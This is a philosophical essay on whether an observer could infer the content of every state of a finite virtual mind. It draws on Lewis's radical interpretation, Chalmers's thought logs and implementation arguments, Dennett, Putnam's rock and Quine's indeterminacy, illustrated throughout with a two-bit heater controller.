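# Whether One Finite Mind Can Read or Fully Model Another

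## What a finite mind is, and what reading it would mean

Philosophers have long asked how one mind can know what another is thinking. The question changes when the mind being studied is finite, meaning that it can be in only a limited number of states. It seems that a patient enough observer could then list every state and write beside each one what it is about. If computer programs can ever be minds, they will be finite ones, because every computer has limited memory. The thesis at issue is that, for any finite virtual mind, a sufficiently capable observer could infer the content of every one of its states.

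Nobody can judge that sentence until its terms are defined. Most of the difficulty lies in defining "state" and "content", but much also depends on what "could" allows.

### Finite systems and virtual minds

A system is finite if it can be in only a limited number of distinct states. A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits each has 10,000 states, if we ignore positions where a dial is stuck halfway between two digits. Most physical objects likewise count as finite only at a level of description where such in-between conditions make no difference.

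A system's state is everything about it at one moment that affects what it does next. In chess, the state includes whose turn it is and whether the kings have moved, as well as the arrangement of the pieces, because all of these affect which moves are legal. In *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, the mathematician Turing (1936) described a clerk who computes on a strip of paper, stops after each step, forgets everything, and leaves a note of instructions for the next sitting. The note must contain enough to carry out one more step and write the next note. Turing treated the note as the counterpart of the clerk's "state of mind"; together with the symbols on the paper, it determines how far the work has got and how it continues. His strip could be endless, but if it has a fixed length and there are only finitely many possible symbols and notes, the whole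 arrangement is a finite system.

A transition table lists the next state and the output for each state and input. The table for a station turnstile has four lines. A coin unlocks a locked turnstile and has no effect on an unlocked one. Pushing an unlocked turnstile lets one person through and locks it again, while pushing a locked one has no effect.

A virtual mind is a mind, or something that works like one, produced by a running program. The opponent in a chess app is a simple example. "Virtual" does not mean "pretend" here. In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist McCarthy (1979) discussed time-sharing systems, which let each user behave as though he had his own computer while one machine served them all. He also imagined robots inside Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Patterns of these cells can work as computers, and McCarthy supposed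 that someone had programmed some of them to study their world and to cooperate and compete in pursuing goals.

The thesis concerns virtual minds because brains may not be finite systems. As McCarthy pointed out, known physics describes the world with continuous quantities, which seem to involve an infinite amount of information. A program on a computer with a fixed memory is clearly finite.

### A heater controller with two bits

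A small example makes the later arguments easier to check. A heater controller has two bits, each holding one of two values. The reading bit holds the last sensor reading, cold or warm. The heater bit holds the heater's setting, on or off. At each clock tick, the controller sets the heater according to the stored reading, then replaces that reading with the new one. Its output is a signal that the heater follows until the next tick.

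Two bits, one for the stored reading and one for the heater's setting, allow four states: cold/off, cold/on, warm/off and warm/on. In each state the next reading can be cold or warm, so the transition table has eight entries.

| State now | New reading | Next state | Signal to heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| cold/off | cold | cold/on | on |
| cold/off | warm | warm/on | on |
| cold/on | cold | cold/on | on |
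| cold/on | warm | warm/on | on |
| warm/off | cold | cold/off | off |
| warm/off | warm | warm/off | off |
| warm/on | cold | cold/off | off |
| warm/on | warm | warm/off | off |

The heater always lags one tick behind the sensor because it follows the stored reading. Suppose the controller is in warm/off and someone opens a window. The sensor reads cold, but the stored reading is warm, so the heater stays off and the controller moves to cold/off. A second cold reading moves it to cold/on. After someone shuts the window and the room warms up, a warm reading moves it to warm/on, and a second returns it to warm/off.

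We can also write the table compactly, using 1 for cold or on and 0 for warm or off. If the reading bit is *r*, the heater bit is *h* and the new reading is *x*, then one tick takes the controller from (*r*, *h*) to (*x*, *r*). The new state doesn't depend on *h*, but *h* is still part of the current state because it controls the heater until the next tick.

### What a state is about

An intentional state is a state that is about something, and its content is what it is about. The main kind is the propositional attitude, a state such as believing or wanting, directed at something that can be true or false. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) gives the example of one person who believes that it is hot outside, another who wants it to be hot outside, and a third who gives it a probability of one half. All three attitudes have the same content but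 lead to very different behaviour, so an observer who identifies only the content misses something important. Attitudes also persist when the person isn't thinking about them, as when someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France.

Whether the heater controller has any such states is debatable. McCarthy ascribed three beliefs to a simple thermostat (that the room is too cold, that it is too hot, that it is OK) and admitted that he did so partly to provoke. Chalmers argues more cautiously that a thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense but plausibly has a representation of the present temperature and a goal for it. That weaker claim is enough for the controller to serve as a test case, whether or not it is a mind.

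McCarthy also supplied a notation that shows what a complete reading would be. He wrote B(*s*, *p*) for the claim that a machine in state *s* believes the sentence *p*. On the natural reading of the controller, B(cold/off, "the room is cold") is true and B(warm/off, "the room is cold") is false. The observer chooses the language of the sentences for convenience, and the machine need not contain any sentences. A complete reading gets B right for every state, including any state that is about nothing, for which B is false for every *p*. McCarthy thought that someone who knows a machine's structure could write down B for that machine. He thought a single formula for all machines in all surroundings was impossible, and he proposed criteria for judging candidates instead.

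A list of a system's attitudes could be infinite even if the system has few states, because it could have infinitely many attitudes in a single state. Chalmers observes that anyone who believes that *p* arguably also believes that *p* or *q*, for any *q*, in the way that a sleeping person still has beliefs. A person who believes there is milk in the fridge would also believe that there is milk in the fridge or the moon is made of cheese, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests recording only the active judgements, or the most significant ones. The thesis can also hold if the observer has, instead of a list, a rule that gives the right answer for any state and any sentence.

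### Identifying, predicting, interpreting, grasping

An observer can identify, predict, interpret or grasp another system. Identifying it means telling which state it is in, and predicting it means telling what it will do. Interpreting it means saying what its state means, and grasping it means being able to think that content oneself. Reading, in the sense of the thesis, requires both identification and correct interpretation.

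The controller shows that someone can identify a system's state and predict what it will do next without knowing what the state is about. Suppose an engineer finds the controller in a drawer, with its labels gone and its wires cut. She has its transition table, written in 1s and 0s. She probes its two bits and finds 1 and 0, which identifies the state. She can then predict, without error, that an input of 1 will make both bits and the output 1. But she can't tell whether the state she found concerns a cold room. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that a thermostat's control mechanism, attached to other devices, could just as well regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train.

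The engineer has full access, so she sees every internal part as well as the inputs and outputs. With black-box access she would see only the inputs and outputs, but she would lose almost nothing here, because after one tick the reading bit equals the value she fed in and the heater bit equals the signal that came out. She would know the whole state without opening the case. Identifying the state better does not bring her any closer to interpreting it.

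The gap would probably remain in a system richer than the controller. Following a suggestion by the philosopher Robert Nozick, Dennett imagined Martians to whom human beings are as simple as thermostats are to engineers. They track Wall Street particle by particle and can predict the Dow Jones's closing figure days ahead without supposing that anyone believes or wants anything. Dennett thought they would still miss something objective. When a broker orders 500 shares, the Martians foresee each movement of his fingers on the telephone, but they don't see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have counted as the same order and had the same effect on the market.

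There is little dispute about the narrower point that prediction doesn't require interpretation. McCarthy said that anyone with a program's complete listing can predict its behaviour by simulating it and its surroundings, without using the concept of belief. Chalmers agrees that an algorithmic account could in principle predict everything an AI system does, often better than an account based on attitudes, though it would leave out why the system did it. Perfect prediction therefore doesn't prove that an observer has read anything.

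It is also possible to interpret a mind without knowing its mechanism. In another of Dennett's examples, an ordinary listener overhears a Mrs Gardner on the telephone to her husband, who is coming home within the hour with his boss and a bottle of wine. The listener can predict roughly what will pull up in the drive without knowing any of the physics in between. Rathkopf, Heinrichs and Heinrichs (2022) make a related point in *Can we read minds by imaging brains?*, that one might learn what a person has in mind from brain scan data without learning much about how the brain works.

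For Rathkopf and colleagues, mind reading means discerning mental content, excluding cases where the subject deliberately sends a message. For example, a paralysed patient might agree with a doctor to count backwards for "yes" and picture a calm lake for "no". A scanner can then detect the answer, but the patient and doctor are communicating by a code. The same exclusion should apply to "infer" in the thesis, since an observer who simply asks has inferred very little. Rathkopf and colleagues also warn against expecting one uniquely right label for a content, because two translations into ordinary language may be equally defensible. A "correct" interpretation therefore has to allow for differences in wording. It is harder to settle whether rival interpretations can differ in more than that.

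Grasping a thought is a further step beyond reporting it. A secretary can correctly report that a mathematician is thinking about the Riemann hypothesis without being able to think about it herself. Chalmers allows for contents that no sentence of our language expresses. Interpreters might need new notation for these, and would perhaps capture them only imperfectly. For the contents of perception, he suggests that an interpreter might have to be given the experience, of redness for instance.

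### Who is observing, and what "in principle" covers

The answer may also depend on the observer's size, meaning the number of states it can be in. The observer may be far larger than the system, as the engineer is compared with the controller; the same size, as with two of McCarthy's Life robots of the same build; or the system itself. A defender of the thesis can choose an observer as large as necessary, because the thesis only requires one that is "sufficiently capable". The thesis could therefore be true even if no finite mind can fully read its equal or itself, the two cases where counting states already raises a difficulty. Some self-interpretation is hard to avoid, however. Dennett argued that beings who observe, theorise and communicate must treat themselves as having beliefs, so his Martians must have the concept of belief, whatever they fail to notice about us.

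Such a reading would be impractical. Each added bit doubles the number of states, and 300 bits allow about 2 × 10^90 states, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. McCarthy remarked that a simulation of a program and its surroundings might run a billion times too slowly to be useful. Dennett called Laplace's scheme of predicting the whole future from physics "grand and impractical," but granted that physical scientists think it works in principle, quantum effects aside.

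"In principle" here means ignoring cost and the quality of instruments, and assuming that the observer has full access and as much time as the work takes. David Lewis starts from the same assumption when he asks how to get from all the physical facts about a man named Karl to his beliefs and desires. The assumption is wholly unrealistic for human beings at present, but much more realistic for computer programs, since, as Chalmers notes, researchers can know nearly all the algorithmic facts about an AI system.

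Unlimited time does not remove the limits set by counting and logic. An observer with one bit of memory cannot hold a different record for each of the controller's four states. McCarthy's Life robots face a logical limit. Although they know the physics of their world and its starting state, they cannot have a method that predicts every pattern in that world ahead of time. If they had one, someone could build a robot that uses it to predict its own future and then does something else. A faster robot would face the same limit, because its prediction would have to be both right and wrong.

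## The argument that every state of a finite mind could be read

The case for the thesis joins a fact about finite machines to a claim about minds of any size. The fact is that one table, however long, can hold everything a finite machine would do. The claim is that what a system believes and wants depends on nothing beyond how it works and how it is connected with the world. Together they give this argument:

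1. The mind has finitely many states.
2. An observer could therefore write down its whole transition table.
3. The table, together with the relevant facts about the surroundings, fixes the content of every state.
4. A sufficiently capable observer could know the table, those facts and the correct theory of content, and could work out what follows from them.
5. Such an observer could therefore read every state of the mind.

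The argument's first steps are fairly safe for a program on a computer with fixed memory. The program's table may be far too long for anyone to write, but the thesis doesn't require that writing it be practical. An observer with full access can also identify the current state by inspecting the memory, but must still interpret it. The argument then depends on the claims that the facts determine the state's contents and that the observer could work those contents out. Either claim could be false, and the second could be false even if the first is true, because the facts might determine an answer that no method of calculation would find.

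### Solving for Karl

*Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) is the classic statement of the claim that the physical facts about a person determine what he believes, desires and means. Lewis imagines that we start out knowing every physical fact about a man named Karl, but nothing about his beliefs, his desires or what he means by his words. The task is to work these out from the physical facts, which include how he moves, what light, sound and chemicals he takes in, the mass and charge of each particle in his body, his physical history, and how his states depend causally on one another.

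Lewis wanted Karl's beliefs and desires expressed both as Karl would express them and as we would. We might learn that Karl would express one of his beliefs as "ownsnay isyay itewhay" without knowing that this means that snow is white. Each entry in the solution gives an attitude, its strength, a time and a sentence that expresses the attitude's content in a given context.

Lewis was asking how physical facts determine mental ones, not how to read a mind in practice. He introduced a "mighty knower", who works from complete physical knowledge to knowledge of Karl's mind, only to dramatise the question. He presupposed that two physically identical Karls cannot differ in what they believe, desire or mean. Anyone who thinks they could differ will reject the argument at this premise.

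The argument about finite minds needs an even stronger presupposition, that a mind's transition table and surroundings fix the contents of its states. A transition table leaves out most of the physical facts, so a computer made of water pipes could have the same table as one made of silicon. If the presupposition is true, the two machines must have the same beliefs whenever their states and surroundings match. That doesn't follow from anything Lewis assumed about Karl.

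The knower gets from the physical facts to the mental ones by using six principles that Lewis drew from common sense about people. Charity requires us to give Karl roughly the beliefs and desires we would have had in his place, including the mistakes we would have made on his evidence. Rationalization requires that his beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does. If his arm goes up, he should believe and want things that make raising it a good idea.

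The other four principles bring in language:

- Truthfulness: Karl should, for example, want to shout "Ionlay!" only when a lion is present, and should believe that his listeners want the same of themselves.
- Generativity: finitely many rules, preferably simple ones, should yield the meanings of all his sentences.
- Manifestation: what he could be brought to say should normally be something he believes, unless he has a reason to deceive.
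- Triangle: his attitudes should come out the same in his language and in ours.

Lewis favoured working out Karl's attitudes first, using the principles of charity and rationalization, and treating his speech at that stage as one more kind of behaviour. Karl's attitudes about speech would then determine what his sentences mean. If the problem could not be divided this way, the knower could try every complete interpretation and keep those that fit.

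Checking every possible interpretation is realistic for a very small system. An interpretation of the heater controller's beliefs must specify whether the controller believes each sentence in each of its four states. With three sentences, "the room is cold", "the room is warm" and "the heater is on", that makes twelve yes-or-no entries and 2^12, or 4,096, possible interpretations, which a person could check by hand. Many can be ruled out quickly. If the controller wants a warm room, for example, it makes no sense to say that it believes the room is warm just when it is about to turn the heater on. However, checking them all might not leave exactly one interpretation.

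In his *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis admitted that he had put the problem too individualistically. Asking about Karl alone would be right only if Karl were unique, so the relevant facts may include facts about other systems of the same kind. An observer of a faulty controller, for instance, might need to know what working controllers from the same production line do.

### A log of thoughts

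Lewis's argument has no link to programs, and Chalmers supplies one. He proposes to start from the computational facts about a system: the algorithm it is running, its state, and whatever matters in its environment. For an artificial neural network, these include its structure, connection strengths, activity, inputs and outputs, and history. He aims to solve for the system's propositional attitudes, much as Lewis wanted to solve for Karl's.

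The product would be a thought log, a running record of the system's attitudes. In Chalmers's example, the log for a chess player shows that it has the goal of winning, judges with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that moving its queen to f8 will win, adopts that move as a goal, and makes the move. Each entry has to record both an attitude and a complete proposition. A list of active concepts would not be enough, because the same concepts occur in a plan to kill humans and in a plan not to. Chalmers would also like the log to show, where possible, the system's reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it.

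Chalmers argues that such a log should be possible if we one day have a complete theory of content and know everything about a system's algorithm and the relevant parts of its environment. We ought then to be able to derive the system's attitudes from the theory and these facts. He grants that nobody has anything close to such a theory and that one may not be possible, though he sees no obvious reason why it shouldn't be. He thinks partial theories, for certain systems or certain attitudes, are likely.

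The conditional is hard to dispute, partly because a "complete" theory would give the right content for every computational state in every environment, and therefore for the state in question. It is an open question whether any such theory is true.

### Information and use

Most existing theories of content use one or both of two principles. On the information principle, a state represents whatever it carries information about, meaning whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions. In Chalmers's example, an edge-detecting neuron represents edges at a certain angle because it fires when they are present and did so in the environment where the organism evolved. On the use principle, a state represents a thing if it drives further processing and behaviour directed at that thing. If boosting a unit in a network makes the system talk about cats or look for them, that is some evidence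 that the unit represents cats.

The two principles can give different results for the same part of a system. The controller's heater bit always holds what the reading bit held one tick earlier. In the state warm/on, the latest reading was warm and the one before it was cold. Under the information principle, the heater bit therefore represents that it was cold at the reading before last. Under the use principle, it is closer to an instruction to heat the room, because it causes heating. The reading bit is easier to interpret, since its "cold" value both correlates with a cold room and leads to heating.

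The phrase "under the relevant conditions" matters because a state can be wrong. If someone moves the controller's sensor into a draught, the reading bit will correlate with the draught from then on. On a theory based only on present correlations, the bit might now count as correctly representing the draught, but it seems better to say that it misrepresents the room. Teleological theories avoid this by using the correlations that held while the system was evolving or learning. On these theories, an observer needs the system's history, which the transition table doesn't contain.

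According to Chalmers, it is widely believed that neither principle will yield a complete theory. Information seems to work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Use works better for those concepts but often leaves several contents possible. Many theorists now combine the two, and Chalmers relies mainly on something like information for perception and on use for thought. The argument depends little on which combination is right, provided that some theory is right and an observer can apply it, but it does depend on how much a thinker's surroundings contribute to content. The philosopher Stalnaker, in *Lewis on Intentionality*, regards Lewis's strategy as the best-developed one he knows that is internalist, meaning that it looks for the source of content inside the thinker.

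### Finitely many states, infinitely many beliefs

Counting a mind's states does not limit the number of its beliefs, since anyone who believes there is milk in the fridge also seems to believe endless statements of the form "there is milk in the fridge or ...". Dennett (1981) met the same difficulty in *Brainstorms* when he asked how a brain could store its beliefs. His essay "Brain Writing and Mind Reading" examines the idea that beliefs are sentences in a code inside the head, which a scientist might one day decipher.

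The computer scientist Marvin Minsky estimated that a machine would need about a hundred thousand pieces of knowledge to behave sensibly in ordinary situations. Dennett thought this was much too low if we also count the obvious ones. For example, he knew that salt is not sugar, that tweed coats are not made of salt, and that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant. He could list similar facts about thousands of things, and then about arithmetic, so his beliefs were apparently infinite and would not fit in his head.

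The natural fix is to store a core of beliefs and add a mechanism that derives the others when needed. But the mechanism needs information about which beliefs to retrieve and what follows from them. If it stores that information as sentences too, it needs another mechanism to consult them, and so on without end. Dennett concluded that a brain must hold at least some of its information in a form other than sentences.

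A defender of the thesis can accept all this and propose logging only active thoughts instead of making a complete list. Dennett's essay offers some support, because it separates beliefs from judgements, the particular thoughts that occur to us one at a time. A finite mechanism with a grammar can represent any of infinitely many propositions if it has to represent only one at a time. But a machine with a fixed memory has no room for very long propositions, so it can have only finitely many different judgements, and a log could cover them all.

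That log would not always show what a person believes, which we often want to know. Dennett describes Sam, a reputable art critic who praises, buys and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Sam may know they are bad and be helping his son out of love, or love may have blinded him. Even if a scientist could decode Sam's deathbed judgement that he had fathered a great artist, it would not settle what he believed, because he might still be deceiving himself. Dennett also doubted that there must be a fact about whether Sam believed the paintings were good.

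The other alternative keeps the beliefs that aren't active but answers questions about them one at a time, or states a rule that covers them. Chalmers mentions a search process that would log every attitude meeting some chosen criterion. For one simple notion of belief, the transition table already contains the rule. Suppose that believing a sentence means answering "yes" when asked about it, and that the machine reads questions word by word. After the words "there is milk in the fridge or", it can enter a state that it stays in whatever words come next, and from which it answers "yes" when the question ends. A single state of this kind covers infinitely many questions. (The questions have to be simple ones, in which everything after the "or" belongs to the second half.)

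On a broader notion of belief, a mind believes everything that follows logically from its core beliefs. Even if the core is small, there may then be no way for an observer to tell, for every sentence, whether the mind believes it. Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical method can tell, for every sentence of standard logic, whether it is provable. The same is true of what follows from certain short lists of axioms for arithmetic. An observer could eventually confirm each consequence by searching through proofs, but when a sentence does not follow, the search might never end. This difficulty remains even if the mind is finite, because it comes from the logic.

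The best reply is to reject the generous notion of belief, which counts every consequence of a mind's beliefs as a belief too. A finite mind can't sort all those consequences either, so most of them make no difference to anything it does. A use theory therefore gives little reason to count them among the mind's beliefs. But Lewis's mighty knower and Chalmers's complete theory then need an account of which consequences of a belief are also beliefs.

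### Programs that might never stop

Chalmers himself suggests a related limit on interpretation, which may arise if a system's attitudes sometimes depend on whether it halts. No algorithm can tell, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop (the halting problem), so if we are algorithmic ourselves, we can't always know the answer.

For example, a program might test the even numbers from 4 upwards, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and open a window when it finds one. In the eighteenth century the mathematician Christian Goldbach conjectured that no such number exists. If he was right, and the program has unlimited memory, it will search forever and never open the window. By the use principle, what the program's states represent depends on what they bring about, which may or may not include opening the window.

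The halting problem concerns programs with no limit on their memory. Chalmers does not discuss machines with fixed memory, for which the difficulty disappears. Suppose a machine has *n* states and its input stays the same. If it has not stopped after *n* steps, it must have been in at least one state twice, since there are *n* + 1 positions in the sequence, counting the start, and only *n* states to fill them. Its state and input determine what it does next, so it will now repeat the same loop forever. The heater controller, given only cold readings, soon reaches cold/on and stays there.

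So an observer need only run the machine for *n* steps. If the input can vary, the observer can start from one state, mark every state that the table allows the machine to reach from it, and repeat this from each newly marked state until no new states appear. This work is also finite, though far more than anyone could do for a machine with even 300 bits. On a computer with fixed memory, the program with the window must eventually find its number, stop for lack of room, or start repeating itself, and an observer could find out which.

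A finite mind may still be unreadable if its surroundings are unlimited. Turing's clerk needs only a limited number of notes to himself, but with an endless strip of paper he can carry out any computation. A finite mind with unlimited paper is therefore part of an infinite system, and no general method can determine, for every computation it starts on that paper, whether the computation will finish. If the content of the mind's states depends on the outcome of such computations, an observer may be unable to read those states even with the mind's complete table. A defender of the argument has to assume that the relevant surroundings are also finite, or that content never depends on how an endless process turns out.

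### Attitudes that belong to no part of the system

An observer who tries to label the parts of a mind one by one may look for something that isn't there. "A Cure for the Common Code?", another essay in Dennett's *Brainstorms*, gives a chess example. A programmer said, in effect, that a rival's program wanted to get its queen out early. The description was a good guide to how the program played, but no part of the program expressed that aim. The habit came from many instructions working together.

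People have similar attitudes. Dennett mentions a child who can easily do sums and has grasped that the order of the numbers makes no difference, but who could not state that fact or understand a statement of it. He also asks what it would take to insert a belief into a brain. Suppose a scientist tries to rewire Tom's brain so that he believes he has an older brother living in Cleveland. When a friend asks the brother's name, Tom may be baffled and withdraw the claim, or he may insist that he is an only child with an older brother in Cleveland. In neither case has he acquired the belief. To succeed, the scientist would have to insert many other beliefs that fit with it.

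These cases count against a dictionary that pairs each part of a system with its own meaning. They count less against the thesis, which is about states of the whole system. An observer with the whole table could find the chess program's habit by looking at how it plays its openings, but she couldn't find it by studying one state in isolation. If the program has the habit at all, it has it in every state, including those late in a game after it has lost its queen. In McCarthy's notation, B would be true of the corresponding sentence for every state of the program. Chalmers likewise holds that a system can have propositional attitudes even if it isn't built around them and has no inner language.

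The thesis requires only that, for each state, an observer could say which attitudes, if any, the system has in that state. Different states may have the same content. For example, the controller may take the room to be cold in both cold/off and cold/on.

The observer may also be able to read a code that follows no rule. Dennett imagines a row of nine light bulbs, which can show 512 patterns and so can stand for the numbers from 0 to 511. If the patterns follow binary notation, someone who has learned the rule can read patterns she has never seen. If somebody has assigned the numbers at random, the bulbs carry just as much information, but she can't work out the last twelve assignments from the other 500. She can still learn all 512 one by one, which would be impossible with a random code for a language of infinitely many sentences.

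She still needs a way to find out what each pattern stands for. Dennett thought that, without a systematic code, the only way was to work out what each representation contributes to the whole system's behaviour. He held that if two translations fit that behaviour equally well, the content itself is indeterminate.

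## Whether a system's workings settle what its states mean

The argument for the thesis assumes that a mind's transition table, together with the relevant facts about its surroundings, fixes what its states mean. This assumption could fail in two ways. The physics of an object might not settle which transition table it has, so an observer would only be reading a program into it. Or the object might have a definite table that fits several accounts of what its states mean.

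### A rock that runs every program

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary open system realises every finite automaton. An open system is one that outside forces can affect, and a finite automaton is an abstract machine with a finite transition table. If he was right, any rock runs every program that could amount to a finite mind.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the proof using the example of a rock between 12:00 and 12:07. Radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing the rock slightly, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. *s*1 stands for all the physical states it passes through in the first minute, *s*2 for those of the second, and so on up to *s*7. The automaton in the example has no inputs and alternates between two states, A and B. If the rock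 counts as being in A whenever it is in *s*1, *s*3, *s*5 or *s*7, and in B whenever it is in *s*2, *s*4 or *s*6, then it goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton does. The same method works for any other rock and any other automaton without inputs.

It also seems to turn the rock into a heater controller. If we label five successive minutes of the rock's existence "warm/off", "cold/off", "cold/on", "warm/on" and "warm/off", the rock has gone through the same states as the controller did when someone opened the window and later shut it.

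Searle (2002), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a lecture he first published in 1990, made a similar claim in less detail. He said the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would be running every program, including any the brain runs.

### What would have happened otherwise

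Chalmers replies that a transition table covers more than what happens on one occasion. If the table takes state P to state Q, the object must go into Q however it got into P, and this must hold for every entry in the table, including those that never come up.

The rock fails this test. If nobody had opened the window, the controller would have received a warm reading and stayed in warm/off, but the rock would still have moved on to its second minute, labeled "cold/off". The run with the window used only four of the eight entries in the controller's table, and nothing in the rock corresponds to the other four. Even the transitions that did occur were unreliable, because a passing cloud might have put the rock into a physical state that has no label.

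The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock warming in the morning sun. Someone could label its successive temperatures 0, 1, 0, 1 and say it is repeatedly switching a bit. But a rock at the same temperature in the evening would cool down, so being in the state labelled 0 does not make the rock go into the state labelled 1.

Other accounts include much the same requirement. Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, requires a system to move reliably between its states in accordance with the model's instructions. According to *Virtual Reality and McDermott's Model of the Mind* (Stenberg, 2005), the computer scientist Drew McDermott also requires this in his book *Mind and Mechanism*. McDermott adds that small disturbances should not upset the mapping. Giving Searle's wall an input would disturb its molecules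 so much that the mapping would need a whole new set of labels.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, answers Chalmers with the weaker claim that over a limited time every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the sequence of states the automaton goes through on a particular run. Chalmers agrees that Putnam's rock reproduces a trace. But if a state's content depends on its use, a trace isn't enough to give it content, because use includes what the state would lead to in other circumstances. Chalmers denies that a videotape of someone's life is a cognitive system, though it also goes through the right sequence.

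### Clocks, lists and separate parts

Chalmers himself showed that requiring reliability alone doesn't keep computation from being trivial. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which goes reliably through a long series of states, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. One dial setting can stand for the run that actually occurs, and other settings can stand for runs that start from states not yet covered. With suitable labels, an object with a clock and a dial meets the stricter test for every automaton without inputs.

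Chalmers concludes that automata without inputs are too simple to describe a mind. Each state has only one successor, so the automaton goes through a fixed sequence of states that eventually repeats. In an automaton with inputs, a state must lead to different successors depending on the input, and a clock unaffected by inputs can't meet this requirement.

An object that keeps a list of its inputs can implement the controller's whole table, including the entries that never come up. Suppose a device sends the heater the right signals and also prints every sensor reading on a paper strip. The device implements the table if we use the latest reading on the strip as the reading bit and the one before it as the heater bit. This is harmless, since the controller is itself little more than a memory for two readings.

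In a more troubling example from Chalmers, one machine outputs zero whatever number it receives. Another computes at length whether the number is prime, but also always outputs zero. If the simple machine also has a dial and a list of its inputs, it counts as implementing the complicated one. Anyone trying to find out whether a system is thinking about prime numbers would want to tell these machines apart.

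His remedy is to describe a state by its parts, each of which must occupy its own region of the object and change by its own rule. In the controller, the reading bit takes its new value from the sensor, and the heater bit takes its from the old reading bit. A drum with four positions could follow the same eight-line table, but it wouldn't implement this two-part description, because no region of the drum holds the reading separately from the heater setting.

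Some false implementations still qualify, but only enormous ones. Every part records the previous state of all the parts, so a three-part device triples in size at each step and is about 5 × 10^47 times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers thought such devices lack the right causal structure, but he left the condition that would exclude them for future work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anderson and Piccinini proposed in 2024 that a physical state should give neither more nor less information about the course of the computation than the computational state it stands for. This would seem to exclude the paper strip as well, because every earlier state can be read from it.

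### The mappings that survive

Several descriptions of the controller pass all of Chalmers's tests. One ignores the heater bit, which leaves a two-state machine that sends the same signals. Others keep both bits but name their values differently. The engineer who found the controller in a drawer has to decide what a 1 stands for in each bit, which gives her four options.

| 1 in the reading bit | 1 in the heater bit | What the controller does |
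|---|---|---|
| cold | on | heats when it is cold |
| warm | off | heats when it is cold |
| cold | off | heats when it is warm |
| warm | on | heats when it is warm |

The two labellings on which the controller heats a cold room produce the same table but assign different meanings to every state. If the bits are 1 and 0, for example, the state is cold/off on one labelling and warm/on on the other. No test of the controller in isolation could decide between them. The labellings on which it heats a warm room produce a different table, but that table is equally true of the device, because renaming a bit's values doesn't change what causes what.

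In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, Stoica (2023) gives a similar example, a device with a knob, a switch and a pointer that each have two positions. Depending on which positions count as "true", the device can be any of eight logic gates, including AND and OR.

McDermott holds that whether something is a computer relative to a given way of decoding its states is an objective fact, just as an object has an objective speed relative to a frame of reference. But he denies that any one decoding is the correct one. Stenberg thinks this concedes part of Searle's point. Searle had allowed that a tighter definition of computation could probably avoid the conclusion that a wall runs every program. His deeper objection was that people assign 0s and 1s to physical states rather than discovering them there, whereas something is a carburettor because of its physical effect.

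Stenberg replies that a digital computer has one simplest mapping from voltages to symbols that preserves the structure of what happens, apart from trivial changes such as swapping 0 and 1. Someone could instead decode a computer by whether it is plugged in and whether it is humming, but this would leave out nearly everything it does.

I think Chalmers wins the argument about rocks and walls, but several descriptions can still be true of one object. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, sees this as a problem for theories like Chalmers's, because the same object might then implement the automata of different minds. Chalmers accepts that a computer running two suitable programs would have two minds, and suggests assigning each mind to the object together with one automaton. That suits the thesis, which concerns the states of a given virtual mind and so already specifies the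 program. Swapping 0 and 1 in that program is structurally trivial, but it matters a great deal if one value means cold and the other warm.

Shagrir argues in *The Nature of Physical Computation* that a system computes partly because its states have meanings. If so, an observer can't establish what an object computes without also considering what it represents. By contrast, Müller (2009) holds in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems* that a machine can manipulate symbols that mean nothing to it. The same switches could be carrying out a logical operation or an addition, and they would work the same way in either case.

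### Rabbits, kitchens and quus

In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist among people whose language no outsider knows. A rabbit runs past, and someone says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean rabbit parts joined together, or a brief stage in a rabbit's life, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. Pointing doesn't help, because pointing at one means pointing at the others. She could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but then she would have to translate "is the same as", and an odd translation of that phrase can compensate for an odd translation of "gavagai". Quine concluded that two complete translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still be incompatible. He thought that all the truths of physics would not settle which manual was right, and that there was no further fact to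 settle it.

Donald Davidson proposed a constraint on the choice. An interpreter who knows only which sentences a speaker accepts has to work out his beliefs and the meanings of his words together, since each depends on the other. Under Davidson's principle of charity, which is similar to Lewis's, she should interpret him so that most of his beliefs are true in her view. If Kurt accepts "es regnet" when it is raining near him, and seldom otherwise, she should take the sentence to mean that it is raining. Davidson accepted that charity leaves some choice, which he compared to the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius, which assign different numbers to the same temperatures.

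Putnam's permutation argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), shows that the truth of a speaker's beliefs doesn't settle what the speaker's words refer to. For example, a system might have the sentence "the kitchen is cold" about a house with only two rooms, a kitchen and a cellar. On the ordinary interpretation, "kitchen" refers to the kitchen and "is cold" applies to cold rooms. On a permuted interpretation, "kitchen" refers to the cellar, and "is cold" applies to a room when the other room is cold. The sentence is then about the cellar, but it is true in exactly the cases where the kitchen is cold. Putnam proved that one can reassign what the words of a whole language refer to in this way without changing the truth value of any sentence in any possible situation. The principle of charity therefore gives no reason to prefer either interpretation, because both make the same beliefs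 true.

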